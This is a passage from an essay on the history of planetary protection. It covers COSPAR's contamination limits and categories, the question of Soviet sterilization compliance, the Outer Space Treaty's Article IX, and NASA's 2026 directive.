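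Viking's landers then found strong oxidants, which destroy organic material, in the soil. They detected no organic compounds or liquid water. The National Research Council's *Recommendations on Quarantine Policy for Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune, and Titan* (1978) proposed new values for Pg: less than 1 in 10 billion for the top 6 centimetres of soil away from the poles, less than 1 in 100 million for deeper soil, and less than 1 in 10 million for the permanent polar caps.

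The committee gave the surface figure "reluctantly". It thought that no Earth organism could grow there, but it knew of no way to turn "extremely low" into a number, and NASA needed a number for the formula. It reached one by multiplying six estimates:

- less than 1 in 100 that there was suitable liquid water
- less than 1 in 10 that a microbe would survive repeated freezing and thawing
- less than 1 in 10 that it would avoid lethal ultraviolet light
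- much less than 1 in 100 that it would find the right organic compounds
- much less than 1 in 1,000 that there were no powerful oxidants
- 1 in 10 that it could live without oxygen.

Multiplying probabilities like this is valid only if each one takes account of the others. The committee took the lack of organic compounds as a sign of how powerful the oxidants were. A place without oxidants would therefore be more likely to have organic compounds, and treating the two as separate obstacles may understate the chance of growth. Without the factor for organic compounds, the product rises to 1 in 100 million. In the example, a lander that needed no sterilization would then need a thirtyfold reduction.

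The committee was probably right that growth on the surface was very unlikely. *Planetary protection issues for the MESUR mission* (Klein, 1993) reports that almost all the specialists who later reconsidered the question thought the committee's values were either appropriate or still too high. They agreed that the chance was tiny but had no good way to decide how tiny, and the formula required an exact figure.

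### Categories replace the formula

By 1981 NASA's scientific advisers had come to oppose the method. The Space Science Board's committee had written that "assignment of numerical probabilities to phenomena that are qualitatively unknown is inappropriate", and Barengoltz and three colleagues quoted it when they proposed abandoning the formula. Three of the four worked at JPL, whose engineers had to comply with the rules, and the fourth, Perry Stabekis, was the contractor on NASA's planetary protection staff. The four said openly that they wanted to relieve missions of unnecessary work.

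They also had practical complaints. The latest values of Pg for most destinations were so low that a mission passed the calculation without taking any precautions. The board had proposed a value for the outer planets, less than 1 in 100 trillion, only because NASA was committed to showing compliance mathematically. The board and COSPAR still wanted engineers to assemble outer-planet spacecraft in clean rooms. NASA was adding requirements case by case, and each new project had to negotiate its own terms. The formula also left out the organic materials in a spacecraft, which could confuse later studies even if every microbe was dead.

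Barengoltz and colleagues proposed turning expert judgement directly into procedures, according to where a mission was going and what it would do there. NASA took a version of the idea to COSPAR in 1982, and COSPAR adopted it in 1984. The five categories remain the framework of the policy. In the 2026 version they are:

| Category | Missions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Mercury or Jupiter's moon Io | Documentation and a flight path that keeps rocket parts away from protected worlds |
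| II | Any mission to a body of interest where harmful contamination is a remote possibility, such as Venus, the Moon, comets and the giant planets | More documentation, with a list of organic materials for some missions |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, icy worlds | Clean-room assembly, limits on accidental impact and sometimes fewer microbes |
| IV | Landers and probes to Mars and, by default, icy worlds | As for III, plus microbe counts, limits on bioburden and sometimes partial sterilization |
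| V | Missions returning material to Earth or the Moon, in addition to their outbound category | Containment of unsterilized material if the return is restricted, as from Mars, and no extra measures if it is unrestricted |

The change made the rules much simpler to apply. Under the 1981 proposal, Galileo, a mission to Jupiter, needed only paperwork, and comet missions, which NASA had struggled to classify, clearly fit a category. COSPAR could also revise a requirement by moving a body to another category. The Moon and Venus, for example, were in Category I in 2003 and are in Category II today.

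But the rules still depended on a guess about growth. The National Academies point out that any fixed level of cleanliness, combined with a limit on Pc, implies a value for Pg. Mars landers that are not looking for life may now carry up to 300,000 spores on their surfaces. In the simplified example, that limit meets Viking's old allocation only if Pg is below about 3 in 10 billion. Engineers no longer have to state a value for Pg, so critics have no explicit number to dispute.

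The categories express the same judgement as the formula, but in words. COSPAR defines a "remote" chance of contamination as one where Earth organisms have nowhere to survive and replicate, or are very unlikely to reach such a place. A 1992 National Academies report called estimating the potential for contaminating Mars "difficult if not impossible", but sorting missions into categories still requires a rough version of that estimate.

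The change also ended the practice of dividing a total risk allowance among missions. Under the 1969 objective, more missions meant a smaller allowance for each. Tennen notes in *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* that the 1984 guidelines removed the overall limit, so a hundred landers could each meet their requirements without anyone calculating the combined risk. However, Category IV missions still had to analyse their probability of contamination, and COSPAR keeps 1 in 1,000 as a guideline for missions that calculate this probability. The 2026 policy also uses probability limits for icy worlds.

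Both methods relied on scientists knowing which worlds mattered. In 1981 Barengoltz and colleagues considered Titan the only moon of the outer planets of particular biological interest, and listed Pg for the others, including Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus, as less than 1 in 100 trillion. Scientists now think that Europa and Enceladus have oceans under their ice, and COSPAR expects that missions to them will rarely, if ever, qualify for Category II. The people who chose the precise-looking older figure did not know about the places where Earth microbes were most likely to grow.

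## Whether the Soviet Union followed the rules

NASA had to document that each of its missions stayed within COSPAR's limits. Besides the United States, only the Soviet Union was sending spacecraft to the planets, and COSPAR could ask for information about Soviet spacecraft but could not inspect them. The National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) recounts that in 1961 the International Council of Scientific Unions called on every launching country to supply the information needed to judge possible contamination. A year later, COSPAR set up a group to help make those judgments.

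Soviet scientists sat on COSPAR's committees at every level, including its executive council, but none contributed to the estimates behind the 1964 lander limit. Imshenetskii, the only Soviet member of the Florence study group, was ill when the others gave theirs, according to Sagan and colleagues.

COSPAR later urged launching nations to report how well each flight had met the requirements, so that it could add up the risk to each planet. Hall conceded that COSPAR did not yet have complete cooperation. His chapter puts the cumulative risk to Mars at about 4 in 100,000 after the American orbiter Mariner 9 arrived in 1971. That figure includes only American flights, although two Soviet landers reached the surface the same year.

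### What Soviet scientists said they did

This silence is the main evidence for the view that Soviet compliance was little more than nominal. The case that a real program existed rests mostly on laboratory work. In his chapter for a joint US-Soviet volume on space biology, Hall drew on a review by V. I. Vashkov and three other Soviet specialists.

American engineers relied mainly on dry heat, while Soviet engineers preferred gas for surfaces. They favoured a blend of ethylene oxide and methyl bromide called the OB mixture. They reported that it was five times as effective as a blend of ethylene oxide and Freon against one common bacterium, and two and a half times as effective against a hardy spore. They also found that it did not harm spacecraft materials, which American specialists still considered an open question.

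Soviet engineers increasingly used gamma rays to sterilize electrical parts that heat might ruin. Leonard Jaffe of JPL had put the necessary dose at 10 million rads, but a Soviet team thought 2.5 million was enough. So a Soviet engineer could honestly report having sterilized a part that JPL would not have accepted as sterile. Soviet researchers also tested irradiated parts after up to three months in storage and found their electrical properties unchanged. Others developed cloth that killed bacteria and looked for alloys and enamels that did the same.

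Nobody would do all this just for show, but it doesn't establish what engineers did to any particular spacecraft. *How the Venus machines were sterilized*, an unsigned article translated from Russian that draws on Soviet technical documents, gives some detail on that. It calls for some caution because it lists the OB mixture as 60% ethylene oxide and 40% methyl bromide, while Hall gives the reverse.

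According to the article, the early planetary probes were treated with ethylene oxide diluted with carbon dioxide, and a Soviet disinfection institute recommended the OB mixture in 1964. Tests also showed that the cooling liquids in the 3MV series of probes contained spores and did not kill bacteria. The researchers concluded that engineers should sterilize the liquids, for example by heating them to 180°C for 45 minutes. Officials approved new rules in May 1966.

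The article quotes the technical description of Venera 4, which reached Venus in 1967. Technicians filled the finished descent capsule with the OB mixture, kept it at 35°C for about 20 hours, then repeatedly pumped out the gas and refilled the capsule with dry nitrogen. The account is specific enough to be convincing, though the gas could not have reached microbes sealed inside solid parts. The documents for later Venus probes do not mention sterilization, and the writer thinks engineers stopped sterilizing them once they knew how harsh the planet was.

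### Zond 2, Venera 3, Mars 2 and Mars 3

Zond 2 left for Mars on 30 November 1964, six months after the Florence meeting. Western observers long debated whether it was meant to land or fly past. The answer came decades later from a Soviet archive, as the space historian Andrew LePage describes in Drew Ex Machina's *Zond 2 Old Mysteries Solved New Questions Raised* (2014). Two days before the launch, Leonid Smirnov, who chaired the commission overseeing the space program, wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee that if everything worked, controllers would try to steer the probe into Mars to deliver commemorative pennants.

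Because of that plan, COSPAR's 1964 limit for landers applied to Zond 2, which probably did not come close to meeting it. The spacecraft belonged to the 3MV series, which had the contaminated cooling liquids, and it flew 18 months before the new rules. One of its solar panels failed to open on time, and controllers lost contact in the first months of 1965. It reportedly missed Mars by 1,500 kilometres that August, three weeks after the American Mariner 4 had passed at 9,850 kilometres.

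Venera 3 hit Venus on 1 March 1966 but sent nothing back from the planet. The Soviet Union announced that it had sterilized the descent capsule. In *Estimation of Planetary Contamination Probabilities*, a study for NASA, Schalkowsky (1966) noted that the claim came only after the fact and without figures, and that some people doubted it.

He tried to bound the risk anyway. In his worst case, the unsterilized carrier craft certainly entered the atmosphere along with the capsule, and there was a 1 in 2 chance that it had recontaminated the capsule. He added these probabilities to get 1.5, then multiplied by a 1 in 100 chance that microbes escaped alive and a 1 in 10 chance that they grew, which gave 1.5 in 1,000. NASA's goal at the time was to keep the total risk from 100 missions to Venus below 1 in 1,000, so a single Soviet flight could have exceeded the limit for all 100. If only the capsule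 had entered, the risk was about 5 in 100,000.

Two-thirds of the worst-case figure came from the carrier. Even if the Soviet Union had proved the capsule was perfectly sterile, the estimate would still have been 1 in 1,000. Critics complained that Soviet controllers, unlike American ones, did not make sure that a dead carrier would miss the planet.

Outsiders knew even less about the Mars 2 and Mars 3 landers. Mars 2 crashed in November 1971, and Mars 3 landed a few days later and stopped transmitting within seconds. Hall mentions data from Mars 2 but gives no contamination estimate for either mission. Outsiders could not calculate one with the formula, because only the Soviet engineers knew how well the landers had been sterilized. With NASA's Viking figure for growth, an unheated lander would have had about a 3 in 10 chance of contaminating Mars, as in the earlier example, while one that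 just met COSPAR's 1964 limit would have had a 1 in 10 billion chance.

There is circumstantial evidence that the Soviets were tempted to cut corners. *The Difficult Road to Mars*, a memoir by the designer Vladimir Perminov hosted online by NASA (2023), describes the Soviet Mars project of 1969. His colleagues slept on folding beds at work, and managers drew up a blacklist of late suppliers before progress meetings. The team gave up on a lander because the spacecraft was too heavy and nobody had the time or energy to finish testing the parachute. Sterilization would have taken up some of the same limited time.

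Calling Soviet compliance "lip service" therefore seems unfair for Venera 4 and probably about right for Zond 2. The evidence doesn't settle the question for Mars 2 and Mars 3.

### The argument for matching Soviet practice

The American scientists Murray, Davies and Eckman argued in *Planetary Contamination II* (1967) that the United States should stop holding itself to a standard that the Soviet Union ignored. Their paper appeared alongside the Horowitz paper on escape and growth.

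*Planetary Contamination II* starts from the fact that a planet has only one history. If Soviet microbes have contaminated Mars, it makes no difference to later biologists that American probes were clean. The paper concludes, according to a summary from the RAND Corporation, the research institute that issued it, that Soviet flights had probably already carried contamination to Mars, Venus and the Moon. More flights were coming, in a program that another RAND paper, *The Soviet planetary missions* (1966), had described as very large, sustained and gradually succeeding.

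It followed that no American precaution could bring the total risk below the level the Soviet Union had already set. The United States could only avoid adding much to it. Rules far stricter than this required were "illogical", because they made missions more expensive and complicated without making contamination significantly less likely. Murray and colleagues compared the problem to fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere, where each country's policy also has to reflect what the others do.

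They proposed that COSPAR estimate how many living microbes Soviet craft had already delivered and how many more they would deliver over the next decade or so. The American contribution could then be a fixed fraction of the Soviet total. To make the estimate, the United States should press for details of Zond 2 and Venera 3, especially how engineers had sterilized them. If the Soviet Union refused, the United States would have "no logical alternative" but to give its engineers more freedom and accept sterilization by gas and other methods that did not use heat.

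### The reply, with numbers

Sagan and colleagues pointed out that the two critical papers conflicted. If Horowitz was right that landers could hardly contaminate Mars, then Zond 2 had not contaminated it, and there was no Soviet level of contamination for the United States to match.

They also thought the proposal was based on a misunderstanding of quarantine, which aimed to prevent even one organism from taking hold. It was "not an immigration policy" for keeping the number of arriving microbes within a quota. If someone throws a lighted match into a dry forest, they wrote, that does not entitle everyone else to throw matches too, because the first one may go out.

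A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that American missions have a 0.01% chance of contaminating Mars under strict rules and a 1% chance under loose ones:

| Soviet chance of contaminating Mars | Total risk, strict US rules | Total risk, loose US rules | Risk that strict rules remove (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 10.01% | 10.9% | 0.89 |
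| 50% | 50.01% | 50.5% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 95.00% | 95.05% | 0.05 |

At a Soviet risk of 10%, strict American rules still remove 0.89 percentage points of risk, which is 90% of the 0.99 points they would remove if the Soviet Union had sent nothing. This holds even though the American risk under the loose rules is a tenth of the Soviet risk and raises the total only from about 10% to 11%, which seems to support Murray's side. Sagan and colleagues reasoned similarly that a chance of existing contamination might justify a proportionate cut in American efforts, which would be small. Strict American rules become pointless only if the Soviet Union has almost certainly contaminated the planet already.

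The table assumes that the two risks are independent, which favours Sagan's side. The biggest unknown was whether Earth microbes could grow on Mars, and the answer was the same for both countries. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they can grow there, and that if they can, Soviet craft have a 90% chance of contaminating the planet and American craft under loose rules have a 10% chance. Taken separately, the overall risks are 9% and 1%, much as before. But loose American rules raise the total only from 9% to 9.1%, because in most of the cases where American microbes would have grown, Soviet ones already had.

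Sagan and colleagues' point about landing sites partly answers this. A Soviet probe that crashed by accident would probably hit somewhere ordinary, where its microbes might die. An American lander might then carry other microbes to the only wet spot for miles.

### Why the United States kept its rules

The proposal also created bad incentives. The American allowance would grow as the Soviet Union contaminated more, and Soviet secrecy alone would loosen the American rules. Sagan and colleagues hoped that a credible American program would make Soviet scientists take the problem more seriously. They wanted to share sterilization technology and suggested "delivering sterilizable batteries to the Soviet Union rather than viable microorganisms to Mars". Both countries had also just signed a space treaty with a clause on harmful contamination.

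NASA also had a more selfish reason to avoid contamination. Hall points out that a spacecraft looking for life must not carry any, or its instruments may detect what it brought from Earth. This reason applied regardless of what the Soviet Union did, and it was probably the hardest to dispute while NASA was preparing Viking.

Data from Soviet missions eventually led the United States to loosen its own rules. After Venera 7 sent back data from the surface of Venus in 1970, American officials cut their estimate of the chance that Earth microbes would grow there by a factor of 100,000. They then lifted quarantine for the planet, except for possible habitats in its atmosphere.

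Outsiders got a much better view of Russian practice after the Soviet Union collapsed. *Mars 96 Planetary Protection Program and Implementations for Mars Environment Preservation* (Debus, Runavot and colleagues, 1997) is an account by French and Russian engineers of how they prepared two small landers and two penetrators for Mars. They sterilized the parachutes and airbags with gamma rays and the French instruments on the landers with hydrogen peroxide plasma. A Moscow laboratory usually checked the landers for microbes twice a week, and when the count rose too high, technicians cleaned the surfaces again and exposed them to ultraviolet light. The final counts were between 210 and 270 spores per square metre, below the limit of 300.

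Mars 96 was lost just after launch, so those spores never reached Mars. But the French space agency had helped plan and carry out the work, so it could see whether the rules were being followed, which no one outside the Soviet Union had been able to do for Mars 2 or Mars 3.

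## The treaty clause on harmful contamination and the voluntary standard behind it

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, while American scientists were still arguing about whether to match Soviet practice. Until then, scientists had requested limits on contamination, but the treaty made avoiding harmful contamination a legal duty for governments. Every country that has sent a spacecraft to another world has joined the treaty. The duty takes up one sentence of Article IX, which doesn't set a limit, specify a method or define "harmful".

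### What Article IX requires

Tennen reprints the article, which has four sentences. Under them:

- States must cooperate, and must act "with due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties.
- States must study and explore other worlds in a way that avoids "harmful contamination" of them. They must also avoid "adverse changes" to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. "Where necessary", they must adopt "appropriate measures" to do this.
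- A state must consult other countries before going ahead if it has reason to believe that its plans, or those of its nationals, would cause "potentially harmful interference" with their activities.
- A state with the same worry about another country's plans may request consultation.

The treaty clause covers contamination of other worlds, such as Mars, if it is harmful, but for Earth it requires an adverse change to the environment. A Martian microbe that never left a sealed laboratory would not meet the test for Earth, however dangerous it was.

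"Where necessary" and "appropriate" leave a lot to each government's judgement, but governments still have a duty to meet. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) concludes that states need some process for identifying contamination risks, designing measures and applying them to missions. A government that sent a lander to Mars without considering contamination would have trouble showing that it had complied with the treaty.

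The contamination duty applies to "studies" and "exploration", while the duty of due regard applies to "exploration and use". A lawyer could therefore argue that mining ice counts as "use" and falls outside the contamination duty. The obvious reply is that mining another world requires exploring it first, but the wording still permits the argument.

A state has to consult other countries only about interference with their activities, so contamination that interfered with nobody's activities would not require consultation. The National Academies trace this part of the article to projects such as West Ford, in which the United States launched millions of small copper wires into orbit in the early 1960s to improve radio communication. The launching state makes the first judgement about whether interference is likely. A worried government may ask for talks, but the article does not explicitly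 require the launching state to agree to them and gives no procedure to follow if they fail.

### How the drafters arrived at it

In March 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy suggesting that countries discuss and agree in advance on any experiment that might hinder other countries' exploration of space. A Soviet draft declaration that year would have allowed such experiments only if the countries concerned agreed, giving each of them a veto. Some delegates to the UN space committee complained that the draft barely touched on contamination. The declaration the General Assembly adopted in 1963 replaced the veto with consultation but still did not mention contamination.

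Meanwhile, the committee's scientific members were following COSPAR's work closely. In 1964 the committee reprinted COSPAR's new sterilization resolution in full, so the diplomats who later drafted the treaty had a numerical limit available.

President Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, and both superpowers submitted drafts in June. Under the American draft, states would take steps "as appropriate" to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies and adverse changes to Earth's environment. That draft had no provision for consultation. The Soviet draft repeated the consultation paragraph from 1963 and added a sentence about avoiding harmful contamination during research. A working group merged the two, which is why Article IX reads like two provisions joined together.

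Contamination caused little argument among the delegates, who were more concerned with whether states would have to disclose their activities and what role the UN Secretary-General would play. Only Japan objected that both drafts did too little to protect the "natural milieu" of other worlds. It proposed an amendment requiring greater care, and suspected that other states rejected it because they feared it would limit what they could do later. The committee worked by consensus, so Japan could have held up the text, but it dropped the matter.

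The drafters probably had more than microbes in mind. A 1959 UN report on space law had listed biological, chemical and radioactive contamination together. *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy* (Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2019), a study for the White House, traces the treaty to concerns about contamination from nuclear weapons and physical interference.

### Three readings of "harmful"

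COSPAR treats contamination of another world as harmful if it would compromise the study of the origins of life or of the chemistry leading to it. Khrushchev's letter and the 1963 declaration suggest that the harm is to other countries' activities. Tennen, a space lawyer, takes a broader view, similar to Japan's. He argues that the law protects the natural environment of every celestial body, whether or not it interests biologists.

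An example shows where the readings differ. Suppose that a government lander melts buried ice on Mars to make rocket fuel, and bacteria from the lander multiply in the meltwater. The ice is in a sealed pocket, so they cannot spread further. Whether this counts as harmful contamination depends on the reading and on who else is interested in the ice:

| Situation | Harm to science | Harm to other states' activities | Harm to the environment |
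|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has studied the ice, and no other country has plans for it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biologists have finished studying the ice, and another country was about to use it for drinking water | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biologists have finished studying the ice, and no other country wants it | No | No | Yes |

The "No" in the first row becomes a "Yes" if "activities" includes missions nobody has planned yet. Harm to science and harm to other states' activities would then overlap a great deal, because COSPAR's rules mainly protect possible future research.

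The treaty's wording suggests that "harmful contamination" is not limited to harm to other states' activities. The drafters used "harmful interference" for activities and "harmful contamination" for celestial bodies. The American draft also included the duty to avoid contamination without mentioning interference.

The history counts against the environmental reading of Article IX. Japan tried and failed to strengthen the text in that direction. The Moon Agreement of 1979 includes an explicit duty to prevent "the disruption of the existing balance" of a celestial body's environment, which would have been largely unnecessary if Article IX already imposed one. The agreement also requires its parties to tell the Secretary-General what measures they are taking. A 1972 proposal would have made them report the specific steps they took to control microbes on and in each spacecraft, but negotiators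 had dropped that detail by 1973. The agreement came into force in 1984, and only a handful of states have ratified it.

COSPAR's reading has little support in the treaty's wording, since the contamination sentence mentions neither biology nor the search for life. Its best support is that governments have applied the clause through COSPAR's rules for more than 50 years, and lawyers interpret a treaty partly by how its parties have applied it. Even so, some of the people Locke and colleagues interviewed thought that protecting future science went beyond what Article IX requires, while others thought it fell short. A government that wanted to adopt a different reading would have some grounds for doing so.

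Tennen argues that COSPAR's policy may fall short of the treaty. By 2002 COSPAR required strict sterilization only for Mars landers that were looking for life or heading for places with water. Tennen points out that several spacecraft had recently been lost at Mars and could have come down anywhere, including places with water. This is a good argument about risk but a weaker one about law, because a treaty that asks for "appropriate measures" lets governments treat worlds differently. The National Academies note that contamination that would be harmful on one body may not matter on another.

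### The scientists who supply the content

Article IX does not mention COSPAR or contain any figures, so scientists can revise the limits without asking governments to renegotiate the treaty. COSPAR has revised its rules at least nine times since 1967, while Article IX has never changed.

COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection does most of the revising. Slides from December 2025 list 12 members appointed by space agencies and 11 outside experts, led by a chair and two vice-chairs (COSPAR, 2025). The agencies are those of the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan, Canada, the United Arab Emirates, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, plus the European Space Agency (ESA). Most members are microbiologists, planetary scientists or engineers. Three more people sit on the panel because of their positions elsewhere, including one from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs.

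The panel reviews peer-reviewed research and submits recommended changes to COSPAR's governing bodies, the Bureau and the Council. After they approve a change, COSPAR publishes the new text in its journal, *Space Research Today*.

The 2026 rules for icy worlds took years to develop. Between 2016 and 2018, a project led by the European Science Foundation recommended that COSPAR define the conditions in which Earth organisms can multiply. In 2022 the panel set up a subcommittee of seven scientists from the United States, France, Spain, China and Canada. The subcommittee presented its proposals to American advisory groups and at meetings in Busan and London, and wrote a paper for peer review. The panel reorganized the whole policy in 2024 but held back the changes for the outer solar system until it had a published study, comments from other scientists and full consensus. Its members endorsed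 the new text on 6 October 2025. The Bureau approved it on 7 November, and it was published in January 2026. Missions already in flight or in advanced development were exempt.

That project was unusual because it began in Europe. According to the National Academies, NASA's science and policy had been the basis for "practically all substantive COSPAR guidelines" up to 2018. NASA adopted rules for the Moon, Mars and Venus in 1963, and COSPAR followed in 1964. COSPAR also followed NASA on the 1969 limit on contaminating a planet and the 1984 categories, and NASA supplied the material for the revisions of 1994, 2002, 2008 and 2017.

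In 2017 the UN space committee "noted the long-standing role of COSPAR" in maintaining the policy as a reference standard and in guiding compliance with Article IX. This gave COSPAR some official recognition but did not make the policy compulsory. Because the committee works by consensus, its members had at least accepted a text that linked the policy to the treaty. A government that follows the policy can cite that text as evidence that it is meeting its obligations. Ignoring the policy breaks no rule in itself, but a government that does so would need another way to show that its measures are appropriate.

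### How a voluntary standard becomes an order

COSPAR describes its 2026 policy as a "voluntary and non-legally binding standard", but states on the same page that everyone working beyond Earth orbit "must implement controls". COSPAR cannot enforce this requirement, so the policy depends on space agencies to turn it into instructions for their staff and contractors.

NASA implements planetary protection through several levels of documents. A general policy directive commits the agency to safety and mission success. Below it are procedural requirements, a technical standard with detailed rules for engineers, and a handbook of advice. The procedural requirements for robotic missions, NASA's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021), carry the notice "Compliance is mandatory for NASA employees". NASA applies the technical standard to outside organizations,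 including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, only as far as their contracts, grants or agreements specify. A contractor's engineer who must keep a lander below a spore limit is therefore bound by a contract, not directly by the treaty.

In 2017 NASA also moved its planetary protection office from the science directorate, which runs the missions, to the office responsible for safety and mission assurance. This should make it easier for the planetary protection officer to refuse something that a science mission wants.

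Partnerships extend the rules to other countries. Unlike COSPAR, NASA has assets it can offer or withhold, and it requires foreign agencies that use them on a mission to follow COSPAR's guidance. The National Academies describe this as "actually enforcing" the guidance.

Europe relies more on shared technical standards. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, a partnership of space agencies and industry, issued a planetary protection standard in 2019 that draws on COSPAR's policy. Like NASA's technical standard, it binds a company when a contract requires it. ESA also has a planetary protection officer who oversees its missions.

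Japan's space agency, JAXA, has its own standard, which COSPAR's slides describe as fully conforming to the international policy. But JAXA also asked COSPAR for a decision on its Martian Moons eXploration mission, which is meant to bring back material from Phobos. The question was whether rock knocked off Mars could have carried living microbes to Phobos. ESA, JAXA and NASA studied this together, and the US National Academies and the European Science Foundation reviewed the results. The studies found that collecting no more than 30 grams, for example, would keep the chance of a sample containing a Martian microbe below 1 in a million, and that meteorites naturally bring far more such material to Earth. After several years, COSPAR agreed that the samples would not need containment.

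Countries with less experience use the panel more directly. The United Arab Emirates proposed a category for an asteroid mission that will fly past Mars on the way, and received the panel's written approval in April 2025. China's engineers have told the panel that their planned Mars sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, follows COSPAR's guidelines.

In all these systems, the country flying the mission certifies its own compliance. COSPAR's panel can review a proposed category, but it leaves the choice of methods to the mission's engineers and certification to the responsible national or international authority. The panel can therefore judge whether China's plan is adequate on paper, but it has no inspectors to check whether technicians in Beijing carried it out, just as COSPAR had none in Moscow in 1971.

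### What replaced NASA's requirements in September 2026

NASA's procedural requirements for robotic missions were due to expire on 24 September 2026, and NASA does not seem to have issued new ones. Instead, a short directive from its administrator, Jared Isaacman, appeared online five days later. Its text is in Cowing (2026), *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*.

Isaacman ordered NASA to start returning immediately to a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission "as a baseline" while it reviews its requirements for every body it explores. The planetary protection officer is to deliver recommendations by December 2026. Missions searching for life in target regions will keep their "existing requirements".

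Isaacman referred to existing requirements, which he could hardly have done if they had lapsed the week before. NASA has also kept rules in place after their expiry date before. Its interim directive *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2017) was due to expire in June 2019 but stayed in place until the 2021 requirements cancelled it. Most likely, then, the 2021 requirements still govern missions looking for life, while other missions are moving to a baseline that NASA has yet to work out in detail.

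The details for Mars depend partly on a team of NASA staff and outside specialists that met in Cleveland in October. NASA chose the outside specialists through an open call, and they include microbiologists, planetary scientists and a professor of international law. Cowing (2026) reported in *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* that the team would give its findings to the administrator in the following weeks. So Isaacman set the baseline before the team reviewing the evidence had reported.

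The gap is larger for crewed missions. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026), a presentation to COSPAR's panel, lists NASA's interim directive on human missions to Mars as cancelled, and its chart of current documents shows no replacement. COSPAR's policy still has a section on crewed missions, which includes the principle that protecting Earth is the highest priority, but NASA employees don't have to follow that policy unless NASA makes it an instruction.

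Isaacman's directive also shows how little COSPAR's status constrains a government. He told staff to engage with partners such as COSPAR "as appropriate, without presuming commitments or timelines". NASA could depart from the existing international rules without withdrawing from anything or asking permission. In this case, though, COSPAR's panel endorsed the same figure on 29 September as an optional alternative to the existing Mars rules.

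### Why states comply

The National Academies call the record under Article IX "impressive" compared with other areas of international law. They say states have followed COSPAR's guidance for five decades without serious disputes over what the treaty means or whether anyone has broken it.

The lack of disputes is weaker evidence of compliance than it looks, because states don't start disputes over breaches they cannot detect. For example, the Soviet Union landed Mars 3 four years after the treaty opened for signature, and outsiders could not tell how well engineers had sterilized the lander.

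American compliance is also easy to explain, because COSPAR's rules were largely NASA's own. The 12 agency seats on the panel make COSPAR unlikely to adopt a rule that a major agency strongly opposes. This keeps compliance high, but it also means the rules have rarely conflicted with what a powerful government wanted to do.

Other countries had different reasons for following COSPAR's standard. Many wanted to fly instruments on NASA missions or use NASA equipment, which required it. For a new space agency, the panel's approval is also an easy way to show that it is behaving responsibly. COSPAR has no way to punish anyone, yet JAXA has sought the panel's agreement even for the extended flight of its asteroid probe Hayabusa2, whose chance of hitting Mars is about 1 in 2 million.

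The people running the missions also benefited from the rules. Most were scientists or worked for scientists, and contamination could ruin their own or their colleagues' experiments. The cost of complying was usually tolerable. Locke and colleagues heard estimates of 3 to 14% of a Mars mission's budget, though they warn that the true cost may be impossible to know. Critics worry more about the research that the rules discourage.

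NASA's influence and the shared interest in protecting science explain most of the record. The treaty probably mattered more as a reason for every agency to have a policy than as a threat, and COSPAR's policy was the obvious one to copy. These causes are hard to separate because they all encouraged the same behavior for most of the period.

Governments may not continue to follow the voluntary standard. The National Academies list several conditions that made compliance easier: few countries were flying relevant missions, the leading one supported the rules, no astronauts went beyond the Moon, and private companies stayed away from protected worlds. More countries now fly to Mars, and both NASA and private companies want to send people there. (Article VI makes governments responsible for private missions, but how governments should supervise those missions is a separate problem.) Past compliance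 under easier conditions is therefore limited evidence of what governments will do when following the rules threatens something they badly want.

### Objections to COSPAR's role

Critics question whether a scientific association should decide, in practice, what a treaty requires. COSPAR's members are scientific institutions and unions, and no legislature authorized them to do this. Its defenders can reply that governments can ignore the policy, that they appoint almost half the panel, and that they have repeatedly chosen to rely on the policy. Locke and colleagues considered having the United States interpret "harmful contamination" for itself. They thought a fresh start might suit new kinds of mission but would require novel legal work and probably damage international cooperation. This is a good practical argument for keeping COSPAR, but it doesn't show that COSPAR's interpretation is right.

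By COSPAR's count, 114 countries have ratified the treaty, but none of the panel's agency appointees or outside experts represents an African or Latin American country. Countries without planetary missions have less practical experience to contribute, but the treaty protects their interests too, and back contamination could affect them as much as any other country.

Some people interviewed by Locke and colleagues also thought that NASA's process gave too little authority to biosafety specialists, technologists, private companies and scientists outside astrobiology. COSPAR has tried to answer similar concerns by publishing minutes and presentations, holding open sessions and inviting companies to take part. This makes its decisions easier to follow, but an invitation to speak gives companies less influence than a vote would.

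A related problem is that the panel's members write some of the peer-reviewed research on which it bases changes. They have published more than 25 papers on planetary protection since 2019, and the paper behind the icy-world rules came from the subcommittee that proposed them. *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy* (Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues, 2026), which describes the guidelines as "globally supported", was also written by panel members. With so few specialists in the field, some overlap is unavoidable. Journal referees and the National Academies, which have written more than 27 reports on the subject, provide a check from outside the panel.

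The last complaint is that COSPAR is too slow. In January 2026, Benardini, Lalime and Spry of NASA's planetary protection staff told the panel in *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework* that the existing rules were "not sufficient" for crewed missions or very large robotic ones, which had been under discussion for years. But a treaty would have been slower still. The Soviet Union proposed a Moon treaty in 1971, negotiators did not finish the Moon Agreement until 1979, and few countries joined it.

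COSPAR's speed also seems to depend on who wants the change. The panel endorsed the Mars proposal eight months after NASA's presentation, at the end of what *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) describes as a year-long consultation. The icy-world rules, which no agency needed urgently, took more than three years from the subcommittee's creation to publication.

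## Quarantine for Apollo and for samples from Mars

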